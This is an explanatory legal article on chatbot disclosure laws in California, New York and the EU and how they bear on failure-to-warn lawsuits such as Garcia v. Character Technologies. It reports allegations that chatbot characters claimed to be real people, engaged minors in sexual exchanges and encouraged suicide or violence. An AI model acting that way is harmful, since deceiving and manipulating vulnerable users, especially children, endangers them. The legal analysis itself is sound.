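# Warning and disclosure laws for AI chatbots and their effect on failure-to-warn claims

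## The duty to warn and why legislatures added to it

Warning and disclosure laws for AI chatbots are statutes that require companies to tell users certain things, such as that they are talking to a machine or that a crisis line can help them. California and New York both passed such laws in 2025. These statutes partly overlap with the common law, the older body of rules that courts have developed by deciding cases. Under the common law, a company that sells a dangerous product without a reasonable warning may have to compensate people the product injures.

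Both bodies of law matter when a chatbot user is harmed. A company lawyer, judge or jury must then decide what the company should have told the user or the user's parents, and whether it would have made any difference. A statute may answer part of this by prescribing a message. But a company can give that message and still omit the warning a court would expect, or the reverse.

### What a failure-to-warn claim requires

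Failure to warn is a tort claim, a civil suit over a wrongful injury. The usual starting point is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Restatement becomes law in a state only when that state's courts adopt it. Section 2(c), as quoted in a review in the online legal journal Jotwell, treats a product as defective when reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks and their omission "renders the product not reasonably safe".

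A failure-to-warn claimant must prove that the seller knew of the risk or could reasonably have foreseen it, that the seller gave no adequate warning, and that this failure caused an injury. A warning does not excuse a careless design. In Compliance Magazine, a trade publication for engineers, explains that under the Restatement the manufacturer must first design out or minimize the foreseeable risks and then warn of those that remain. Claimants often plead failure to warn both in strict liability, which concerns the condition of the product, and in negligence, which concerns the conduct of the company.

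A seller need not warn of a danger that is obvious to foreseeable users or generally known, such as that a kitchen knife cuts, because the warning would add nothing. This exception probably covers less for chatbots than it seems to. Most adults know that a chatbot is software, but they may not know what months of intimate conversation with one might do to a depressed fourteen-year-old, and the fourteen-year-old may not know either.

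The most difficult question is whether a warning is adequate. A company that gives an inadequate warning is in no better legal position than one that gives none, according to FindLaw's *Legally Adequate Warning Labels*, and the Restatement's commentary offers no objective test of adequacy. The Jotwell review says that the standard has "bedeviled courts and commentators alike". It backs a proposal by the scholars Henderson and Twerski to require a "reasonable alternative warning", which would make the claimant show what the company should have written. One reason to require this is that a warning costs almost nothing to add, so, as Open Casebook's *Products Liability* points out, leaving one out can look negligent even if it would have prevented only a few injuries. Yet each added warning makes users a little more likely to ignore or misunderstand them all.

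### Why the claim is uncertain for chatbots

Product liability law developed around tangible goods, but a chatbot is software that people use over the internet, and its output is words. If a court decides that a chatbot is a service, or that its words are the real source of the harm, the strict-liability version of the claim may fail, leaving the claimant with ordinary negligence. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* adds two complications: a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful as it changes, and several companies may have helped build and supply it.

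Foreseeability depends on how broadly one describes the risk. A developer can foresee that some of its many users will be suicidal or dangerous to others, but not which ones. OpenAI has relied on the narrower description in a Florida federal case over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it had no way to know his plans and owed nobody a warning that might have stopped the attack. Section 2(c) refers to risks that the product poses, which favors the broader description when the injured person is the user, but the question is harder when a user commits a crime against a third party.

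Warnings for chatbots are also hard to word. A drug label can list side effects because every tablet in the box is the same, but a chatbot writes a new reply each time, and one fixed warning has to serve both a user who wants help with algebra and a user who is describing a suicide plan. Character.AI, an app for conversing with invented personalities, carried a small notice that everything its characters say is made up. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports that Megan Garcia, whose son died after months of using the app, argued that this notice was neither reasonable nor effective. The notice was accurate, but it did not mention dependence, depression or any other injury. Garcia also alleged that many of the characters insisted they were real people when users asked.

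### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In Garcia's lawsuit, a court gave an early answer to some of these questions. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and up. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, in exchanges that became romantic and sexual. He withdrew to his bedroom and quit the basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with one of the characters. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had earlier worked on a similar language model.

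In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. At that stage, a judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether they support a plausible claim. The court dismissed the claim against these defendants for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others go forward. It also declined to hold yet that the chatbot's output was speech, a holding the defendants had hoped would bar the whole suit under the First Amendment.

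The court held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, and not from ideas or expressions within it. Florida follows the older *Restatement (Second)*, which gives examples of products (an automobile, a water heater, a chair) but no definition. Courts elsewhere had generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products, and had rejected claims that a video game or the *Dungeons & Dragons* books had led someone to violence or death. But a Florida trial court had found Lyft's ride-hailing app to be a product in a suit by a man who said the app had distracted the driver who hit him. Garcia objected to the app's content, specifically what the characters said about sex and suicide. She also objected to its design: the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and gave its characters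 human mannerisms such as stuttering.

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, treats this separation of design from content as critical to the ruling. The separation will be difficult to apply. The court accepted that the conversations themselves may have harmed Sewell, and reasoned that the alleged design defects had made those conversations possible. A claimant could make the same argument about nearly any harmful chatbot reply.

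The defendants had also argued that they owed Sewell no duty of care because they had no special relationship with him. Garcia conceded that nobody had physical custody of him, and the court found no authority for her theory that control over the app was a substitute. But the court found a duty under a separate Florida rule, which applies to anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others and who is in a position to control that risk. Garcia made many allegations that the defendants knew of the risk, including that Google had refused to release the earlier model to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that its employees had worried that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to the text. The court accepted this broad description of foreseeability as sufficient at the pleading stage.

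The failure-to-warn ruling was narrow. The defendants challenged causation and did not ask the court to find their existing notice adequate. They argued that Garcia had not alleged that she monitored her son's technology, used parental controls or routinely read the warnings that come with software. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida agreed that causation matters a great deal. In Florida, a plaintiff who never read the label or already knew the risk loses under both strict liability and negligence. But the judge knew of no authority that requires a plaintiff to plead a history of heeding warnings. Whether a warning would have changed anything was a matter for evidence, and at the pleading stage it was enough for Garcia to allege that she would have kept Sewell off the app and sought other help had she known of its dangers.

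No jury heard that evidence, because the parties settled on confidential terms. The order is one trial judge's reading of Florida law at the first stage of a case. Other courts may find it persuasive, but it does not bind them.

The next answers may come from California. *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), a suit by the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, pleads failure to warn in both strict liability and negligence. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California (2026) coordinated it with other ChatGPT cases in San Francisco. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen such suits by July, and that plaintiffs' lawyers predicted 50 or more and years of litigation. On December 1, 2026, the families were still waiting to learn whether the law would hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing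 OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

### Negligence per se

In an ordinary negligence case, the jury decides what a reasonably careful company would have done. Negligence per se lets the claimant take that standard from a statute. The claimant must show that the defendant violated the statute, that the victim belongs to the class of people it protects, that the harm is of the type it was meant to prevent, and that the violation caused the harm. Suppose a statute requires fences around swimming pools to keep small children from drowning. The parents of a toddler who drowns in an unfenced pool can rely on it, but an adult guest who slips on the wet tiles cannot, because the statute was not meant to protect adults or prevent falls.

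US states differ on how much the breach proves. In some, it is conclusive proof of carelessness. In others, it creates a presumption of carelessness that the defendant can rebut by showing a good excuse. In still others, it is one piece of evidence for the jury to weigh. In all of them, the claimant must still prove causation.

Garcia made a claim of this kind too, relying on a Florida statute that bars simulating sexual activity live online for a viewer whom the sender knows, or should know, to be under 16. The defendants replied that the conversations did not amount to that. The court found that both sides had offered only conclusory statements on this point, and let the claim proceed. It did not discuss whether suicide is the type of harm the statute is meant to prevent, which could well have been the harder question at trial. Four of the eight cases in the motion to coordinate the ChatGPT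 suits plead the same theory, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

A disclosure statute written for chatbots gives claimants a law that plainly applies to the defendant. How much it helps them depends on the purpose of the disclosure the defendant failed to make.

### Four kinds of message

| Message | What the user learns from it | Illustration |
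|---|---|---|
| Identity notice | The user is dealing with an AI system and not a human | "This character is an AI, not a person." |
| Crisis referral | Where to find help, once the user has expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The number of a suicide hotline |
| Suitability notice | The product may not suit a certain group | "Companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors." |
| Hazard warning | Using the product carries a particular risk of harm | "Heavy use can deepen depression in teenagers." |

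Chatbot statutes mainly require identity notices and crisis referrals. California's SB 243 and New York's companion law require both, while Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires chatbot providers to give only an identity notice. SB 243 also requires a notice about suitability for minors, according to *SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later California bill. Failure-to-warn claims, by contrast, mainly concern warnings about hazards.

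In Garcia's case, an identity notice would have addressed her separate consumer-protection claim, which alleged that Sewell believed the characters were real. It would have done little to address her failure-to-warn claim, which depended on what she would have done had she known that the app was dangerous. A crisis referral comes after the danger has appeared and normally reaches only the user. A suitability notice is closest to a hazard warning because a parent might act on it, but it does not tell the parent what the harm is.

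Legislators acted largely because of teenagers' deaths linked to chatbots. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* counts seven states that introduced chatbot bills in the 2025 session and credits the lawsuits against Character.AI. The group campaigns on the issue and has an interest in making that claim, but lawmakers themselves have cited the deaths. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, includes a finding that several teenagers died after a chatbot exploited them.

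Legislatures began with notices, the milder option, partly for political reasons. In 2025 California's legislature also passed AB 1064, which would have kept companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and promised to build on SB 243 instead. Notices also have a practical advantage over the common law, because a company can learn before anyone is hurt what it must display, and an official can check whether it did.

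California went further in September 2026, when Newsom signed "Adam's Law", named for Adam Raine. It makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including self-harm content and emotionally manipulative replies. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that OpenAI helped shape the bill and then supported it. The AI LEAD Act would address the common law's uncertainty more directly. UIC Law Library explains that the act would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers, with failure to warn as one of the grounds.

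## Deciding which notices a chatbot must give

To decide which notices it must give, a company needs to determine whether the law covers its system, who the user is, what the notice must say, and when the user must see it. The answers depend on where the user is. SB 243 applies to chatbots available to users in California, and New York's companion law, Article 47 of the state's General Business Law, applies to personal use within New York. Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies to systems on the EU market, wherever the company has its offices. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026. California's rules change on January 1, 2027, and again on July 1.

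| | California (SB 243) | New York (Article 47) | EU (Article 50(1) and (5)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 1, 2026 | November 5, 2025 | August 2, 2026 |
| Is the system covered? | Yes, if it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Yes, if its design simulates a relationship through memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue | Yes, if it interacts directly with people |
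| Who is the user? | Anyone, with extra notices for a user the operator knows is a minor | Anyone using it personally, at any age | Anyone, in wording that suits children if they may be in the audience |
| What must the message say? | Identity notice, if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human or the user is a known minor; break reminder for known minors; crisis referral; suitability notice | Identity notice; crisis referral | Identity notice, unless the fact is obvious |
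| When? | Reminders to known minors at least every three hours; crisis referral when the user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm; no set time for the rest | Identity notice at the start, once a day, and at least every three hours; crisis referral on detection | No later than the first interaction, with reminders in riskier settings |

### Is the system covered?

California bases its notice requirements on what a chatbot can do. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) reproduces the act, which defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The act excludes bots used only for customer service, productivity, technical assistance or a similar business purpose. It also excludes video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and stand-alone voice-activated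 speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response.

A general-purpose assistant may be covered even if its maker does not sell it as a companion. The business exclusion applies to chatbots used "only" for business purposes, and many people who use an assistant for spreadsheets also talk to it about personal matters such as divorce. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, concludes that the definition probably covers general-purpose chatbots that can recall past interactions and meet a user's social needs when prompted. An app company that rents its language model from another developer is not exempt, because the operator is whoever makes the platform available to users.

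New York's definition is narrower. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* lists three features that an "AI companion" must combine: it retains information from earlier sessions to personalize the interaction, it asks unprompted emotion-based questions, and it sustains an ongoing dialogue about personal matters. An assistant that remembers a user's divorce but never brings up feelings on its own would not meet this definition. New York also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, a test that is easier to satisfy than California's "only". A company therefore has a better argument in New York that its general-purpose assistant is not covered, though the argument weakens if the company has the assistant open conversations by asking how the user is feeling.

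The EU rule is the broadest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply it to general-purpose chatbots, customer-support bots, voice assistants, coding agents and AI companions, among others. A retailer's AI help desk needs no notice under the two American laws but needs an identity notice in the EU. The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system (or has it developed) and offers it under its own name. It also covers open-source systems and systems launched before August 2026. EU legislators gave older systems until December 2, 2026, to meet a separate rule on marking AI-generated content but allowed no extra time for the identity notice.

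Providers owe no notice where it would be obvious in the circumstances to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are dealing with an AI system. Under the European Commission's approach, the provider first identifies everyone reasonably likely to use the system, including unintended users, and then considers what an average member of that audience would notice. If the audience includes children, elderly people or people with disabilities, the provider must expect less of that average member. The Commission would limit the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", and points out that people who know chatbots exist may still fail to recognize one.

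Its examples of obvious cases come mostly from closed settings: a code-review bot available only to professional developers, an internal assistant for trained staff, and a diagnostic tool for trained health professionals. It also lists AI built into home appliances and characters in a single-player game that plainly has no other human in it. The obvious cases do not include robotic pets that closely resemble live animals, realistic human avatars in virtual reality, or help-desk chatbots whose replies a customer might take for an employee's.

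The Commission says that a provider cannot rely on the exception where the public includes vulnerable people to whom it is less obvious that they are interacting with an AI. On this reading, the exception is almost useless for a companion app open to the public. The Commission's reading is arguably stricter than the Article itself, which refers to a reasonably observant person. A provider could make this argument in court, since the guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

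The guidelines came out on July 20, 2026, thirteen days before Article 50 began to apply. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) put off formal adoption until translations were ready. The translations are now online, and the Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on November 5, describes the guidelines as adopted.

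### Who is the user?

New York requires the same notices for minors and adults. The EU does too, but a provider whose system may reach children must word and present the notice so that children understand it.

California has separate rules for minors until the end of 2026. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are interacting with AI, even if no reasonable person would be fooled. It must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

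SB 243 does not define when an operator "knows" that a user is a minor, and it does not require operators to check ages. A birth date on a sign-up form clearly counts as knowledge, but it is less clear whether a user's mention of ninth grade to the chatbot does. An operator that never asks users their age may owe a teenager only what it owes an adult, which gives it a reason not to ask.

Adam's Law removes that incentive. It began as state senator Stephen Padilla's SB 1119 and became law on September 10, 2026. An operator must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. For apps, Eichen and Leong explain, determining age will mostly mean requesting an age bracket that the phone's operating system collected when the user set up the account. When that signal cannot establish the user's age, as often happens in a web browser, the operator must meet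 a standard that California's attorney general is still writing. Under the proposed version, a user's own statement of age would not be enough.

### California's six-month gap

Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's provisions on known minors. Section 1 of SB 1119 does this by re-enacting the part of the code that contains the identity notice and the crisis protocol without those provisions. It sets no effective date, so the deletion takes effect on January 1, 2027, under the usual California rule. Section 2 replaces them with new protections for children, but the notices among these become operative only on July 1, 2027.

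From January through June 2027, California's companion chatbot statutes will require an operator to tell a known minor that the chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person would be misled. The three-hour reminder and the duty concerning sexual content will also lapse, but the crisis protocol and the suitability notice will remain. The age rule has no delayed date, so operators must start distinguishing children from adults in January, six months before they must give children any notice specific to them.

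The enacted text does not explain the gap, which looks like a drafting oversight. Two other bills from the same session dealt with the same chapter of the code, but neither fills the gap. SB 300 would have kept the notices to known minors and tightened the rule on sexual content. It passed the Senate 38 to 0, but according to CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026), the Assembly moved it to the inactive file on August 30 at a member's request. SB 867 became law on the same day as Adam's Law. A summary on GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) page mentions a duty to tell minors that they are interacting with AI, but the enacted text only defines "toy" and bans, until 2031, toys that contain companion chatbots. An operator that has already built the three-hour reminder would be unwise to switch it off for six months, even if the statute permits it.

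When the new rules start in July, an operator that admits children must tell them, in language suited to a child, that they are dealing with an AI system. It must repeat this periodically during long sessions, though the law sets no interval. The default limits for a child are one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change them. Under SB 1119, an operator that concludes that a child is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm must alert a parent with a linked account or connect the child directly to the 988 crisis line or a similar service. It must also tell children with linked accounts that it may contact a parent.

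Another provision of SB 1119 calls for usage reminders, "disclosures" that a child is likely to notice and understand, and other protective features related to the risks that the operator has identified. It does not specify what the disclosures must contain. One could read it as requiring the operator to tell children about the dangers in its own risk assessment, which would be a true hazard warning, or as a rule about plain language.

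### What must the message say, and when?

The sentence "You are talking to an AI, not a human" can serve as the identity notice in California, New York and the EU. California requires a notification that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human". New York requires the operator to state, aloud or in writing, that the user "is not communicating with a human" (New York State Senate, *Notifications*, 2025). The EU notice must convey that the user is interacting with an AI system. Character.AI's old notice that everything its characters say is made up would probably satisfy none of these laws, because a human can make things up too. The European Commission rejects the label "assistant" on its own, a general statement that a website uses AI, and technical phrases such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models).

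The laws differ on when a company must tell users that a chatbot is not human. New York always requires operators to give this notice. In the EU, a provider that omits it must be able to show that the user was obviously interacting with an AI. For adults, California requires the notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. By displaying one line of text, a company could avoid spending a good deal on legal advice about whether its characters are that convincing.

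New York has the most exact timetable. The operator must give the notice at the beginning of an interaction, but need not give this first notice more than once a day. It must then repeat the notice at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The statute does not define a continuing interaction, so it is unclear whether a ten-minute pause restarts the three-hour period. California requires the notice at the same interval but, for now, only for users the operator knows are minors.

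Article 50(5) requires that users have the information, in a "clear and distinguishable manner", by the first interaction, but it doesn't say how often to repeat it. The European Commission says in one place that a single prominent notice before a person's first interaction will usually be enough, and in another that the provider should give the notice at least once at the start of each session. Repeating it every session is safer. The Commission thinks periodic reminders will probably be needed for children, for AI companions that may foster emotional attachment, and for conversations in which users may express distress. The system must also disclose what it is whenever a user asks or seems confused about it.

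Relying on terms of service is another mistake. The Commission says that a disclosure found only in terms and conditions is insufficient, because people often do not read them. New York's notice and California's general identity notice and three-hour reminder must all be "clear and conspicuous", and a clause deep in a contract is not. The one possible exception is California's suitability notice. SB 243 requires operators to disclose, on the app, browser or other format through which people reach the platform, that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors", but it does not require this disclosure to be conspicuous. An operator might argue that a line in its in-app terms is enough, but that argument is weak, and the notice is short enough to display separately.

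Both American laws forbid companies to offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for suicide and self-harm. California's protocol must prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must include a referral to a hotline or text line if the user expresses such thoughts. The operator must publish details of the protocol online. New York's protocol concerns what the user writes. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) calls for "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm, with a referral to the 988 line or a similar service on detection. If the software misses a veiled remark, a New York operator can argue that its efforts were reasonable. That argument is harder to make in California, because the law there ties the referral to what the user says rather than to whether the software detects it.

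### Other states

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* that twelve states had passed companion-chatbot laws by September 2026. The laws in California, Hawaii and New York are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require an identity notice and a crisis protocol, so a company that meets New York's timetable has a reasonable base. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, and Hawaii's has no exception for business bots. All but New York and Rhode Island add protections for minors. Colorado and Georgia also require operators to estimate users' ages, though Georgia does so only in proportion to the risk of sexually explicit content. Washington requires providers to prevent a chatbot from expressly claiming to any user that it is human. If a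 user in Oregon continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving a hotline number, the provider must intervene further, following clinical best practice. Connecticut also forbids offering minors a companion bot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions.

### A seven-hour session

Suppose that in November 2026 a 15-year-old opens a companion app at noon, in the day's first session, and talks to one of its characters until 7 p.m. without a break. At 4:30, the user writes about wanting to die. The app meets all three definitions, and the operator knows the user's age from the sign-up form. Which messages the app must give depends on where the teenager lives.

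| Time | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | Disclosure that the user is interacting with AI; suitability notice on the app | Notice that the user is not communicating with a human | Notice that the user is interacting with an AI system, in words a child understands |
| 3 p.m. | Reminder to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | The same notice again | Probably a reminder, though no law fixes the hour |
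| 4:30 p.m. | Crisis referral | Crisis referral, once the system detects the remark | No crisis referral under Article 50 |
| 6 p.m. | Second break-and-identity reminder | The same notice again | Probably another reminder |

SB 243 sets no time for the first disclosure or the suitability notice, but it makes sense to give both at the start of the session. If the teenager mentions suicide again at 5:15, the operator should repeat the referral, since neither American law limits it to once per session. Only the user in California gets a reminder to take a break.

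If the same session took place in California in February 2027, during the gap, the app would no longer have to give the 3 p.m. and 6 p.m. reminders, and it would have to give the noon disclosure only if a reasonable person might mistake the character for a human. By August 2027, the app's default settings would end the session at 1 p.m. unless a parent had changed them.

The operator in the November example could send and log every message on time without warning the user of a hazard. The Californian teenager would have received five messages by 7 p.m. Three say that the chatbot is an AI, one gives a hotline number, and one says that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. None says that hours of conversation with a character could deepen a depression or make it harder to turn to other people. SB 243 also doesn't require any message to a parent. The suitability notice goes to "a user"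 of the platform, so a mother who has never opened the app would not see it.

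## What a missing or completed notice does to an injury claim

In California, a missing notice can give an injured user the right to sue. In New York and the EU, the disclosure laws themselves provide only for enforcement by public authorities. A company that gives every required notice may still be liable for failing to warn of a hazard.

| | What a breach gives an injured user | What public authorities can do | Does compliance protect the company? |
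|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | A direct claim for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater; perhaps a presumption of negligence | Sue under the state's general unfair-competition law | Only from claims based on the breach |
| California, Adam's Law (from July 2027) | A child's direct claim for actual damages | Seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, or $15,000 for an intentional one | Only from claims based on the breach |
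| New York, Article 47 | No direct claim; perhaps negligence per se | Seek an injunction and up to $15,000 a day | From penalties; otherwise it is evidence of care |
| EU, Article 50 | No claim for damages in the AI Act; perhaps a presumption of defect under another law | Fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | From fines; otherwise it is evidence |
| AI LEAD Act (proposed) | A product "deemed defective" for inadequate warnings | Sue for damages and injunctions | No, but the court may consider it |

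### California's direct claim

Section 22605 of SB 243, in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), creates a private right of action for anyone who suffers "injury in fact" as a result of a violation. The claimant can recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus reasonable attorney's fees, and can ask for an injunction. The claimant must prove a violation, an injury and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness or a common-law duty, or persuade the court that a chatbot is a product.

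ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI 'Companion Chatbot' Regulation* (2025) interprets the $1,000 minimum as allowing claims without proof of monetary loss. That seems right, because California's unfair-competition law requires both injury in fact and lost money or property, while SB 243 requires only injury in fact. Serious distress would probably qualify as injury in fact, but merely not having seen a notice probably would not.

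The SB 243 claim covers violations since January 1, 2026, because California courts presume that a new statute does not apply to past conduct. Adam Raine's parents cannot use it because their son died in April 2025. Newer plaintiffs do not always use it. In her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) against OpenAI, a woman suing as Jane Doe brings six counts, including failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence, but none under SB 243.

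*Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured, Via Algorithm* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a suit filed in Los Angeles in the first week of December 2026 pleads a breach of California's chatbot law. This is presumably SB 243, since Adam's Law is not yet in force. Nadeze Connelly is suing Google and Cloud Whale Interactive Technology, which makes the companion app PolyBuzz. She alleges that a YouTube advertisement led her nine-year-old daughter to the app, which Google's store rates for ages 17 and up, and that a character posing as a classmate described having sex with her.

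The girl allegedly indicated in an early chat that she was under 13. The court may therefore have to decide whether a company "knows" what a user has typed to its chatbot. It may also have to decide whether Google is an operator, since an app store arguably makes the chatbot platform available to users.

### California's presumption of negligence

A breach of SB 243 may also support an ordinary negligence claim, which lets the jury consider everything the company did, not only the missing notice. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, negligence per se is a presumption that the defendant was careless, which applies once the claimant proves the usual elements. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it acted as a prudent person who wanted to obey the law would have.

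Section 669 does not create a duty of care where the common law recognizes none. An operator would probably cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counseled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a professional. A claimant could reply that the pastors had not created the danger, while the operator built and promoted a product that worsened the user's condition. That reply is strong if the chatbot encouraged the suicide and weaker if it only failed to respond to a remark.

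If the common law does impose a duty, the crisis protocol requirement fits section 669 well, because it is meant to prevent suicide and self-harm and to protect suicidal users. An operator with no protocol would struggle to rebut the presumption. An operator whose software missed one veiled remark could argue that it maintained a protocol, as SB 243 requires, and that a prudent company would have missed the remark too. The claimant would answer that the protocol must include a referral whenever a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

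The identity notice is a harder case. Operators owe it to adults only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, which suggests that its purpose is to prevent deception. That mistake causes the injury when an elderly man falls on his way to meet a character he believes is a real woman, but not when a teenager becomes dependent on a character despite knowing that it is software.

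The argument for a broader purpose relies on the legislative history and the rules for minors. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) presents notification as one of several ways to protect users from "psychologically harmful chatbot behaviors". Known minors must also receive the notice even when nobody would mistake the chatbot for a person, and the three-hour reminder repeats the notice along with advice to take a break. This is a good argument for reading the reminder broadly, since it would make little sense if deception were the only concern. For the adult notice, the narrower reading, that it is meant only to prevent deception, is more convincing.

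### Compliance as a defense in California

California courts usually treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care, not a complete defense. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), for example, the state's supreme court held that a drug company could be liable for inadequate warnings even though it had met federal labeling requirements.

*Ramirez v. Plough* (1993) is an exception. A mother who could read only Spanish gave her baby an aspirin product with an English label warning of Reye's syndrome, a rare disease of the brain and liver. The baby developed the syndrome and suffered severe brain damage. The mother argued that the manufacturer, which advertised in Spanish, should have warned in Spanish. Statutes and regulations required the warning in English and left other languages optional. The California Supreme Court adopted that rule as the tort standard, reasoning that legislatures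 and agencies were better placed to decide which languages a label needs.

*Ramirez* might help a chatbot company defend the wording or timing of a notice that SB 243 prescribes, but it would not excuse the absence of a warning about dependence or depression. A company could argue that California has likewise chosen which notices users need. But the aspirin label in *Ramirez* already carried a hazard warning, and the dispute was only about what language the warning had to be in. SB 243 requires no comparable warning. Section 22606 also makes the act's duties "cumulative" to those under other law and forbids reading the act to relieve an operator of those other duties.

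### What a child can sue over under Adam's Law

Adam's Law lets a child sue over a missing AI notice, although *A Victory for Children*, a California State Senate press release on the bill, omits this from its list of grounds for suit. The notice is one of the first five duties in section 21812(d), and a child can sue over a breach of any of them. The other four are the crisis protocol, safeguards such as usage reminders and disclosures, the parental defaults, and reasonable measures against harmful output. Public prosecutors can sue under the act over a missing risk assessment, a failure to determine ages, the sale of personal information or an inaccessible interface, but a child cannot. An earlier draft let children sue over any violation, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature.

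The claim requires actual harm to the child. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". Parents can sue on the child's behalf but cannot sue under this section for their own loss. The act requires operators to have a "mechanism" for giving the AI notice, so an operator whose normally working mechanism failed once could argue that it did not breach the act.

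Under SB 243, an injured minor can currently claim at least $1,000 for a missed three-hour reminder. The reminder requirement lapses in January 2027. Adam's Law has no such minimum, so a child who does not receive its new AI notice after July can recover only actual damages. SB 243's minimum will still apply to violations of its crisis protocol, its suitability notice and its notice to users who might be misled. Both laws preserve duties under other laws.

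### New York

New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek an injunction and penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1703 Enforcement* (2025), the penalties go to a state suicide prevention fund rather than to the injured user. The section does not mention private suits, and *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, concludes that users have no private right of action.

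A breach may still matter in a negligence suit. In *Elliott v. City of New York* (2001), the state's highest court explained that violating a state statute that imposes a specific duty is negligence per se, while violating a city ordinance is only evidence of negligence. Article 47 is a state statute, and the duty to give a notice every three hours is specific. The duty to make "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts is not much more specific than ordinary care, so negligence per se would add little to a claim based on that duty.

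A company would answer that a claimant should not be able to use negligence per se to get a remedy that the legislature left out. A New York trial court accepted that argument in *Lugo v. St. Nicholas Associates* (2003), where the claimant relied on the Americans with Disabilities Act. But New York courts regularly base negligence per se on traffic laws, which do not give crash victims a right to sue either. The question is open for Article 47. Even a claimant who wins on that question must show that the notice was meant to prevent the injury, which is as hard to show for New York's identity notice as for California's.

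The attorney general does not appear to have sued anyone under Article 47 yet. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies as the first state action against an AI chatbot, but Kentucky had to rely on other law.

### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would create a federal product-liability claim that individuals, classes and attorneys general could bring. Section 101(c), on warnings, closely follows the Restatement's test and keeps the common-law requirement that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. It defines an adequate warning as one a reasonably prudent person would have given, with enough information for an ordinary user. It also keeps the exception for obvious risks but presumes that a risk is not obvious to a user under 18, so a company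 could not simply assert that every teenager knows chatbots can be addictive.

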